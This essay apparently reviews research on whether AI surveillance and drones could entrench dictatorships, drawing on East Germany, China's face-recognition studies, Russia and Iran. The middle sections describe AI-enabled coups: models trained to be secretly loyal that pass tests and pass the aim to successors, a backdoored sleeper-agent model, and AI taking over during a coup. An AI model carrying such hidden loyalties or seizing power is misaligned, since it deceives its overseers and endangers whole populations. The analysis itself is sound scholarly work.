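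Historians still disagree about the main reason the police held back. The crowd was much bigger than the authorities had prepared for, and some militiamen had stayed at home. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask what to do. Krenz promised to call back, but Hackenberg could not wait and told the police to act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz rang to approve, the march was nearly over.

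Soviet policy had made all of them less sure of themselves. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German uprising in 1953. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev had said publicly that every nation should choose its own path, and his troops stayed in their barracks. Hungary believed him and opened its border with Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. An official in Leipzig could still have ordered the police to shoot, but he would have had to rely on hesitant local men, with no one to help him if they failed.

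Nine days later, Erich Honecker's own colleagues forced him out as leader. On 9 November Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer who ran passport control at a Berlin crossing, got no clear orders from his superiors and let the crowd through the Wall. The Stasi tried to destroy millions of documents, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi*, but it did not fight to save the state.

Better surveillance would probably have made little difference in Leipzig. The leaders already knew who their critics were and where the crowd would be, but not whether their own men would obey, and none of them wanted to be the one to test that.

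### What the informants left behind

The Stasi's informants did lasting harm all the same. Stasi districts recruited informants at different rates, so similar neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have different numbers of them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared such counties after German reunification. Where there had been more informants, people trusted one another and public institutions less for many years afterwards. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment, and fewer were self-employed. Comparing neighbouring counties helps rule out the possibility that the Stasi simply recruited more informants in places that were already unhappy, provided the counties did not differ in some other important way.

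Distrust both helps and hurts a ruler, because people who distrust one another find it harder to organise but also seem to build a weaker economy. AI might change that balance. Someone who knows that a machine reads his messages may distrust his phone but still trust his neighbour, whereas an East German had to wonder whether his neighbour was an informer. It may take decades to learn how AI surveillance affects trust and the economy, as it did in Germany.

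### How North Korea survived

The regime in North Korea has survived nearly everything that ended other dictatorships. Power passed from Kim Il-Sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson in 2011. The country lost its Soviet patron, and a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people even by the lower estimates.

The regime did this mostly with paper files and human informers. It grades families by their political loyalty. Neighbourhood units of a few dozen households report on their members, and a whole family can go to a prison camp for one person's offence. Separate security agencies watch the army and one another.

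North Korea's regime also had help that no surveillance system could provide. Chinese troops saved it in the Korean War, and China now accounts for most of its trade. Its nuclear weapons deter an invasion. Senior officials in Pyongyang live much better than everyone else and could lose everything if South Korea absorbed the North, so they have no good alternative to supporting the regime. Even so, Kim Jong-Un did not take their loyalty for granted, and in 2013 he had his uncle executed.

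North Korea's totalitarian regime has lasted for more than 75 years without AI. But it is an unusual survivor among hundreds of autocracies, and its isolation has kept it poor. Caplan called the choice between staying closed and keeping up with other countries the totalitarian dilemma. AI might ease it by letting such a regime stay closed without falling so far behind.

### Foreign powers and failing economies

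Foreign powers directly removed only 16 of Svolik's 303 leaders, but that count leaves out the Soviet Union's decision to stop protecting its allies in Eastern Europe. An East German government with its own obedient drones might not have needed Soviet tanks, but it would have needed chips, software and repairs, and few countries can provide all of these. A small dictatorship that bought its police drones from a Chinese or American company would depend on that supplier much as East Germany depended on Moscow, and the supplier might be able to switch the drones off.

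Economic trouble also weakened East Germany. In late October 1989, its planners told the leadership that living standards would have to fall by 25% to 30% just to stop the foreign debt from growing. Caplan is right that Stalin and Mao survived much worse. Other researchers have also concluded that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues point out that this conclusion came from data that recorded only transitions to democracy. If a crisis replaced one dictator's regime with another's, it was recorded as no change, so the evidence that dictators can safely ignore a crisis is weaker than it looks.

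Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, shares Carvalho's fear that rulers who get their income from AI would no longer need their people's work. Workers could then no longer put pressure on their rulers by striking. The Polish trade union Solidarity had about ten million members at its height in 1981, and its strikes forced the communist government to negotiate. But replacing workers this completely requires robots that can do physical work cheaply, as well as AI that can do office work. Until a country has both, its rulers will still need some human workers.

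### Plotters and successors

A man who wants to overthrow a dictator has to find out who else would join him, and asking is dangerous. Geddes describes the problem as a game between two groups of officers, a minority who want to seize power and a majority who would rather stay in barracks. Almost all of them care most about acting together. In her illustrative numbers, the eager officers get 5 if everyone joins the coup and 4 if nobody moves. They get −20 if they act alone, and −10 if they stay loyal while the others take over. If p is the chance that the majority will join, acting is better for them than waiting when

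5p − 20(1 − p) > 4(1 − p) − 10p,

which means that p must be above 62%. By the same method, the reluctant officers will join only if they think it at least 83% likely that the eager ones will act.

Whether a coup succeeds depends on what officers believe about one another. In Spain in 1981, plotters seized parliament and expected the rest of the army to go along. King Juan Carlos phoned the senior commanders to say he would resist, and the coup collapsed. Geddes quotes one conspirator as concluding that next time they should cut the King's phone line.

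AI surveillance would make it much riskier for officers to build up that confidence. If a plotter must approach ten colleagues, and each conversation has a 20% chance of reaching the ruler, he has only an 11% chance of escaping detection. Svolik's figures suggest that such surveillance could remove the threat of coups, which have ended most dictators' rule. It would do less to protect their regimes, many of which survive a coup anyway.

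AI could also make succession more dangerous for a regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a ruler who has amassed great personal power dies. Giving one man more power made military-led regimes last longer but made party-led ones fall sooner. AI that let a party leader ignore his colleagues could therefore keep him safe until he died but leave his party worse off afterwards, unless he could hand power to an AI system. This is a reason to doubt that such tools would benefit China's Communist Party, even if they benefited its leader. However, the regimes studied all needed human officials, so the pattern may not hold if machines replace most of those officials.

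### Soldiers and crowds

AI could make the biggest difference to rulers whose soldiers might refuse to fire. In Romania in December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally his own government had called. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed, he ordered the security forces to clear the streets. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, according to Svolik, and Ceaușescu was dead within days.

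A dictator can survive a commander's refusal if enough other soldiers obey. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the students in Beijing's Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and found other commanders who would, and in June their soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

Machines would reduce the number of men a ruler needs. If one person could direct 100 armed drones, 80 operators could replace the 8,000 men in Leipzig. Suppose only one recruit in a hundred were willing to kill unarmed neighbours. The ruler would then have to search among 800,000 people to find 8,000 such men, but among only 8,000 to find 80. He could also keep the 80 in another city, where they would never meet anyone from the crowd. No army can yet do this with fully autonomous weapons, but remotely controlled drones already let a soldier kill people he will never meet.

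Replacing soldiers with drones would undermine the way peaceful protest usually works. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that non-violent movements do better partly because they attract many kinds of people and lead soldiers and officials to change sides. Protesters can't persuade a drone through family ties, as they might a soldier. They could still hope to influence the drones' operators, foreign governments and the people who keep the electricity running, but they would have fewer people to win over.

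Someone would still have to give the order to use force, however. In Leipzig, the leaders hesitated as well as the militiamen. Hackenberg was waiting for Krenz to call back with a decision, and obedient machines would not have made that decision for him. They might have made Krenz bolder, since he would not have had to fear a mutiny. Or he might still have held back, because he would have had to answer for a massacre without Soviet support.

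### Coups that need few people

The same machines could help somebody else take power. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if AI could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and workers, a very small group could seize a country and run it without anybody else's consent. They worry about this happening in democracies as well as dictatorships.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. A head of government could openly insist that military AI obey him personally instead of the law. A company or faction could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons. Or someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to him while they appear to serve all their users.

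A secret loyalty could spread without further effort from the person who planted it. Suppose the head of an AI company has two trusted engineers train a model to favour him. The model passes its tests, helps build its successor and gives it the same hidden aim. The army buys the successor because it is the best available. Years later, the software in thousands of drones, radios and command centres could act for him at once. Hadshar adds that the company head might not need to control most of the army. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest not to intervene, as the Spanish plotters hoped to.

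Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive testing. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than carrying out a plan to overthrow a government, which would have to adapt to events and stay hidden from people looking for it.

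If AI makes coups easier, it may shorten dictators' time in power even as it makes their subjects easier to control. Those subjects would gain little, because a usurper with the same AI would need their consent no more than his predecessor did.

### Who would control the machines

A ruler who replaces his generals with software has new insiders, the people who train, update and repair it. There are far fewer of them, so he can watch them more closely and pay them more. But each is more dangerous to him than a general was, because an engineer with the right access may only have to change some code, whereas a general has to persuade his colonels to join him.

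Dictators have long tried to keep powerful generals in check by setting up rival forces that watch one another, as North Korea does. A ruler could likewise buy AI from several suppliers and give no single system control of all his weapons. A plotter would then have to subvert several systems at once, but the ruler would have to make sure that the systems did not share a flaw or a supplier. He would also need skilled people to check each system, so he would still depend on some of the people he wanted to do without.

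The AI itself might refuse a ruler's orders. Developers can train models to turn down unlawful orders, and Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models prohibit them from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. If every copy of a model reliably refused to fire on civilians, a ruler would face something like an army in which every soldier refused at once. But a government that builds its own models can train them to obey, and anyone who has a model's files can usually retrain it to drop its refusals. This protection is strongest where the ruler has to rent AI from a company he doesn't control, and weakest in countries with their own AI industries, which are also the countries that could do the most harm.

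Perhaps no ruler could control such systems. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of every government, including the strictest, and compares an autocrat who tries to command AI to one who tries to stop polluted air at his border. Laws work by threatening punishment, which doesn't deter software. Some AI agents already manage their own money and run on networks of computers with no central owner.

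This argument is insufficient on its own, because a dictator doesn't have to punish a program if he can retrain it or cut its power. A police system in his own data centre is also much easier to switch off than an agent spread across a worldwide network. The argument is stronger if the state cannot function without the software. If the software ran the tax office, the power stations and the army, switching it off could bring down the regime too.

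A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup would be an excellent opportunity for it to take over. A dictator who takes this risk seriously might therefore keep his human soldiers. If he doesn't, he might lose power to the AI, which would help his subjects only if it treated them better than he did.

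Rulers would also have to survive the transition. A government that has begun to replace its officers with machines still needs them until the machines are ready, and the officers can see that they will be replaced. Hadshar notes that most powerful people would lose from an extreme concentration of power, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Generals and ministers who expect to lose their positions in five years have more reason than usual to act against the ruler while they still have authority.

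## What AI surveillance has done to protest so far

No ruler has yet replaced his officers with machines, but several have spent years equipping their officers with AI. Most of the research on how this has affected protest comes from China, and nearly all of it concerns the face recognition that Chinese police bought in the 2010s, before language models could read messages for them.

Nobody can count the protests that surveillance has prevented. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) notes that most protests in China involve a few dozen or a few hundred people, end quickly, and target local officials rather than the regime. That may be because the state stops larger protests before they form. But the pattern would be much the same if most people were content, or if they feared prison for reasons that predate AI surveillance.

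### Using the weather as an experiment

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) showed this pattern by matching nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 firms that make face recognition and 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, which the GDELT database had collected from news reports. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and the area around it) rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

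A prefecture with a lot of AI would tend to have a lot of unrest even if the AI worked well, because unrest leads the police to buy AI. The researchers therefore needed something that made unrest more or less likely by chance, and they chose the weather. Few people will protest during a thunderstorm, and police purchases of AI don't affect the weather.

A statistical program searched 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest. It also took into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, since fine weather won't bring out a crowd that has nothing to protest about. The researchers then asked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Their model was roughly

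unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors.

AI is the number of contracts the police had signed by the previous quarter, and weather is the amount of unrest that the conditions predict. The coefficient b is the effect of weather on unrest at an average amount of AI, and c is the change in that effect with one standard deviation more AI. If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative. In the simplest version, b was 0.918 and c was −0.227, so one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of protest weather by about 25% (0.227 ÷ 0.918). Conditions that led to 20 extra incidents in a prefecture with an average amount of AI would lead to about 15 in one with a standard deviation more.

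The researchers repeated the calculation with different controls for income, population and government revenue. They also ran a placebo test, using face recognition that public banks, hospitals and schools had bought. If the real cause was good local government or a taste for new technology, those purchases should have appeared to reduce unrest too. The paper's coefficients give these results:

| What a prefecture had one standard deviation more of | Reduction in the effect of protest weather |
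|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 25% to 29% |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 62% to 70% |
| Face recognition in banks, hospitals, schools and the like | about 5%, which could be chance |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | about 1%, which could be chance |

High-resolution cameras without face recognition did not suppress unrest.

### How much the result can bear

This is the best causal evidence so far that AI helps an autocracy control its people, but the estimate is imprecise. In the version with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval for police face recognition runs from a reduction of about 2% to about 54%. Two of the four versions are statistically significant only at a looser threshold than economists usually require. The placebo result is reassuring, but if the police and placebo estimates are independent, the gap between them could be due to chance.

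The reduction of a quarter associated with face recognition applies to the surge in unrest when conditions favoured it, not to all unrest. In average weather, unrest was lower by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation more AI, and with all the controls even that difference could be due to chance. Prefectures with more of both AI and cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because the police had bought both where they expected trouble.

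Although the weather varied by chance, police chose how much AI to buy. Those who bought a lot may also have recruited more informants or put more pressure on neighbourhood officials, and the researchers had no measure of either. They did check police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and neither explained the result. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly, so the method depends heavily on the information about unrest elsewhere. If places with a lot of AI respond differently to news from other cities for some other reason, the researchers would mistake that difference for an effect of AI.

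Only about a quarter of the incidents in the unrest data were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. The data might also miss incidents if police who buy AI work with censors to keep unrest out of the news. The researchers reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the effects were similar for protests, demands and threats, even though some of these are more sensitive than others.

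In an interview for MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, Martin Beraja said the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". He and his colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they write that they do not conclude that China's stability rests primarily on AI, and add "(yet)". They claim only that AI supplies part of the state's power to coerce.

### Unrest as a source of better software

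The paper's title refers to a possible cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the money and data from those contracts help firms make better AI, and better AI strengthens the regime. To test whether the contracts help firms, Beraja and colleagues followed those that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above average in the previous quarter. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers, so the increase was not limited to police software. The contracts did not seem to harm firms without them.

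Firms that won police contracts had not been pulling ahead of other firms beforehand, so earlier growth is unlikely to explain their gains. They later produced more than firms whose first contract came from a hospital or another non-police body in a place with similar unrest. The estimated gain depends on the method. According to SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, the 2021 draft of the paper found about three extra government products and four extra commercial ones.

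The number of products is also a crude measure of progress, since a minor application counts as much as a major advance, and the researchers describe most of the products as small inventions. They also did not test whether the newer software was better at suppressing unrest, which would complete the cycle. Still, the study weakens the hope that dictatorships will always hold back their own access to new technology. Caplan's totalitarian dilemma assumes that a closed regime falls behind, but here repression created demand for one kind of innovation, in a country that was trading with the rest of the world.

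### Cameras, face recognition and neighbourhood workers

The closest later test is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protests within 200 metres, though some may have moved 200 to 400 metres away.

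The study's main findings match those of "AI-tocracy", though it covers far more protests. It also suggests why cameras and face recognition differ in their effects. A protester can avoid a camera by walking around the corner, but face recognition lets the police learn who organised the last protest and visit him before the next one. However, the link between face recognition and fewer protests is a correlation, and the cities that bought the technology may have had fewer protests for other reasons.

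The effect may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that constant monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more carefully at first, but they then get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. If this applies to protest too, studies of the first few years after police buy a system will overstate its long-run effect.

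Many of the people who stop protests in China are neighbourhood workers in red armbands or vests. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, interviewed some of them in Shaanxi province. Many neighbourhoods give each worker ten points a month. Workers lose one point for missing a visit to someone on a watchlist and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action, and lost points can mean lost pay. Guo found that both cameras and workers were associated with fewer protests, but only adding workers made a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. Unlike a camera, a worker can promise to get a broken heating system repaired or warn someone what will happen if he keeps complaining.

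The government can also use machines to watch these workers. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), the sociologist Han Zhang and his team studied 51,611 government contracts and found fewer protests in cities that digitally monitored their neighbourhood staff. The workers must carry phones that track their movements and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. This partly answers Lian's argument that enforcers can shirk, because a phone can verify visits and patrols. It gives a ruler less assurance that a policeman would fire on a crowd.

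### Pei's case for labour and organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei goes further and argues that China's system depends mainly on people and party organisation rather than technology. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as ordinary informants, mostly without pay. That share is close to the Stasi's in East Germany. But he told Kuo (2024), in *The Sentinel State*, that China's main domestic secret police force probably has only about 100,000 agents, and that it would need more than eight million to match East Germany's ratio of agents to inhabitants.

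China can manage with so few because the Communist Party spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. Party bodies called political-legal committees coordinate them at every level of government. Pei says no other dictatorship, even in the Soviet bloc, had such a bureaucracy. The system concentrates on known targets. Two watchlists together cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, and local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one target around politically sensitive dates.

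If ten million people were on the lists and teams of five watched only a tenth of them, the state would need five million watchers, two and a half times the number of uniformed police. Pei thinks an economic slump that turned another 1% of the population into potential threats could overwhelm the surveillance system. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he says technology would not necessarily save money, because cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country. Local governments, which pay about 85% of domestic security costs, are short of funds.

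Pei relies mainly on local government yearbooks. These describe staff and campaigns, but the details of the technology are secret, so the yearbooks probably make the human part of the surveillance look larger than it is. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. He also says technology makes China's police much more effective than the Stasi, since they can locate a traveller as soon as he turns on his phone.

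Pei's account and "AI-tocracy" are compatible. Face recognition could reduce unrest by identifying people for neighbourhood workers to visit, in which case it would do little in a country without such workers. More recent AI might contribute more, however. Only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns people such as dissidents or members of banned religious groups. The rest describes what is going on in society, and Pei says that bringing such information together is very hard. Language models are good at summarising millions of short reports.

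### Comparing dictatorships

Studies of many countries can show whether China is typical, but they are worse at separating cause from effect. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) used V-Dem's ratings of governments and data from a project that records protests to compare autocracies that relied on digital repression to different degrees. Democracy Digest quotes its conclusion that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protest.

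That could be because the repression works. It could also be because governments that already have strong police, loyal officials and growing economies face fewer protests and can afford surveillance. Governments may also buy surveillance because they expect protests, as Chinese police did, which would instead make it look less effective than it is. A comparison of countries can't show which bias is larger unless something random, like the weather, changes the amount of unrest.

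The link between AI surveillance and regime survival is weaker still. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the same three researchers wrote that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 but nearly 25 years after that. Digital tools spread during the second period, but military coups also became much rarer. Few governments had useful face recognition before the mid-2010s, when the increase was already well under way, so AI can't explain it.

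According to the Social Science Research Council, the book *Repression in the Digital Age* argues that a government under threat can leave the internet on and monitor it, or shut it off. Monitoring lets security forces pick out particular opponents, while shutdowns tend to accompany larger and less selective violence. A fall in mass killing could therefore mean that surveillance is working rather than that a regime has become gentler.

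### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

During the covid pandemic, a phone app in China showed each person a green, yellow or red code. A red code could bar people from trains and public places, or even confine them to their homes. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people the system sent into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal, which makes the system Kafkaesque even in the strict sense.

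In 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors tried to travel there to protest, officials turned their Covid health codes red. The authorities in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later admitted that this had happened to 1,317 people and punished five officials. It was an efficient way to stop a protest, because the state had a list of the people with a grievance and could confine them without sending anybody to their homes. But it worked only briefly, and in July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat them. The next day, regulators announced that they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

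No such list existed for the White Paper protests that November. After ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi, many Chinese people blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims, and crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised Beijing partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital. He thinks the government needed to act within the first 24 hours to stop other cities from copying the first protests. Even instant AI warnings would not have removed that delay, because officials would still have had to decide what to do.

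Surveillance helped the government more after the protests. Some protesters told reporters that the police had traced them through their phones, and officers detained or pressured a number of protesters. Beijing also gave up most of its covid controls on 7 December, less than two weeks after the protests began. The cost of those controls had already been rising, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. But they showed that people in a heavily watched country could still protest in many cities at once, and that the state could give in on a policy while hunting for the people who had demanded the change.

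The hunt did not necessarily turn the wider public against surveillance. Guo found that many people in China did not expect to become targets, and 46% of those she surveyed had no interest in petitions or protests. A message that cameras could help look after children and the elderly raised support for surveillance by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Some respondents may have hidden their doubts, but these results are evidence against the idea that resistance grows with each visible abuse.

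### Stopping protesters in the Moscow metro

Russia has used face recognition against individual protesters more openly. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

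Glukhin had protested alone and peacefully, so without the cameras the police might not have bothered to find him. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and reported in 2023 that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. The police had caught most of them after demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the police also began using the system to prevent protests, by stopping known activists in the metro on days when protests seemed likely.

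The cameras were only part of a much larger crackdown. The Russian monitoring group OVD-Info counted nearly 20,000 arrests over anti-war protests in 2022, most of them made on the spot. A new law allowed up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the army. Anti-war protests shrank within weeks, but nobody can say how much of that was due to face recognition, because protesters faced so many threats at once.

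Face recognition has since spread to metros outside Moscow, according to reporting cited by Sania and colleagues. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that SORM, the state's system for intercepting calls and messages, now transcribes phone calls in real time. The authorities can also compare a phone's location with camera footage, so an activist who covers his face but carries his phone may still be identifiable.

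### Iran from the hijab cameras to January 2026

In September 2022, a young woman named Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". A United Nations fact-finding mission later cited credible figures that security forces had killed as many as 551 protesters.

Iran's police announced in April 2023 that cameras would identify women without a headscarf, who would first receive a warning by text message. Cameras can easily detect this offence because it happens in public and identifying it doesn't require guessing anyone's beliefs. Even so, women kept breaking the rule, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Because so many did, each woman faced a smaller risk of punishment, and the government would have had to fine a huge number of people to restore obedience.

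In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 of Iran's provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias against the protesters, and that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". If so, the security forces killed more than fifty times as many people as in 2022. This figure is a possibility rather than a count, and a government that killed on this scale would have strong reasons to hide the bodies and the records.

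Besides the cameras, Iran had been building its own version of SORM with Russian help. Neither stopped people from protesting. As in earlier dictatorships, the regime's survival depended on men who were willing to shoot, so obedient soldiers would be more useful to an autocrat than even perfect cameras.

### Why the size of the crowd matters

The three countries' experiences differ partly because punishing people takes time. If a city's police could question 200 protesters a day, and cameras identified everyone who marched, they would need five days to question a thousand marchers but almost 14 years to question a million. Face recognition helps the police most with the smaller march, where every protester can expect to be questioned. After the larger one, they can arrest only the organisers or a random few, and someone deciding whether to join can see that he is unlikely to be arrested.

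Kuran's model of revolution implies that a state that catches protests early may never face a million protesters. The visible failures of surveillance in China and Iran are a biased sample, since protests that surveillance prevented don't become famous. The Chinese studies partly correct for this by covering many small incidents as well as rare large ones, and they find that face recognition prevents some unrest. But their estimates come from ordinary years, so we can't use them to predict what would happen in a crisis like Iran's.

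They also describe older technology. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* reports that Chinese public bodies and companies want to feed data from cameras, satellites, social media and social services into AI models that would predict unrest. One way to judge such a system would be to compare protests that take weeks to organise with those that follow a sudden shock, like the fire in Urumqi. If the system can detect people's plans, protests that take weeks to organise should become much rarer. Protests like the ones after the fire would be harder to predict, because nobody was planning them the day before it.

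## Could one regime cover the world and last for centuries?

Even a system that foresaw every planned protest in China would protect the Communist Party only inside China. To rule the world permanently, a regime would have to spread until no outside power could threaten it, and then survive events that nobody can foresee. Clare calls these steps domination and entrenchment.

### Conquest by arms or by growth

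A conqueror would have to disarm or frighten off every other country with nuclear weapons, and nine countries have them today. Amodei fears that powerful AI might make this possible. But nobody could rehearse an attack to disarm them, and one surviving nuclear-armed submarine could destroy the attacker's largest cities.

A country might instead grow so rich that the others stopped mattering. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", explores this idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger keeps the same share of the total. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output, so a larger economy may also grow faster. In Davidson's simplest model, output at time t is

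Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60% of world output and the rest have 40%, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the first group's output has grown tenfold, its share has risen to 86%. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, the share is 98%.

The leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. A bigger obstacle is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI might earn the most by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, but then the factories and the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the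 world only if its government tried hard to stop technology from spreading, against the interests of its own companies.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would stop once AI had replaced the people who know the secrets, because spies would have nobody to recruit. That might protect the design of the leading country's AI, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

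Davidson calls his ideas speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. Wealth also doesn't guarantee control over other countries. North Korea produces a tiny share of world output, yet far richer countries have not dared to remove its government.

### Capturing a state or a world institution

A small group could avoid most of this work by taking over a country that already leads. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote and elect whoever offers the best material benefits. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In one version, the oligarchs eventually dominate the world.

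Such a group could forbid companies to sell technology abroad, because it would not depend on the companies' owners or on voters. This makes capture more dangerous than an ordinary country's attempt to pull ahead. But capture would give the group control of only one country. It would still face other states' nuclear weapons, and democratic allies would have a strong reason to leave the alliance once they realised what had happened.

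A tyrant who captured a world institution today would gain little power. The United Nations, for example, has no army of its own and depends on its members for troops and money. That could change if states gave an institution machines to enforce its decisions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how two countries might agree to do this. They would train an AI to interpret a treaty, design all their military and police machines to obey the treaty as the AI interprets it, and inspect each other's machines so that even enemies could trust the deal.

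MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that such agreements could bind both sides forever, even if both came to regret them. If most of the world joined, whoever controlled the interpreting AI could control the members' armies without a battle. The plan requires inspectors who can reliably tell what a model is trying to do by examining its internal workings, which nobody can do yet. Such inspectors would also be more likely to find a secret loyalty before anyone could use it.

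### Dictatorships that help one another

Free countries could also disappear without a single world ruler if many similar regimes kept one another in power. There is more evidence about this possibility because governments already trade in surveillance.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mostly from companies' announcements and news reports. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For the 100 largest economies, the average number of deals per importing country was as follows:

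| Exporter | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies signed more than twice as many deals as the other countries, probably in part because they are richer. China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies, but its exports did go disproportionately to such governments. Compared with China's exports of other advanced technology, the chance that it sold surveillance AI to a country was 22 percentage points higher if the country was an autocracy or weak democracy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

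Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to fall at the same time. A government that is cracking down may both buy surveillance AI and harass the opposition, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

More recent purchases have been large. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports a study by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, which found that eleven African governments had spent at least $2 billion on systems that recognise faces and number plates, mostly from Chinese companies and with Chinese funding. Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, but that is only about $2 per inhabitant, enough for cameras in parts of some cities and far too little to monitor everyone. A government can still aim a small system at its opponents,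 and in Mozambique the researchers found cameras in places where the opposition was concentrated. They found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Bencherif argues in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that a ruler now needs little more than a loan agreement to acquire such tools.

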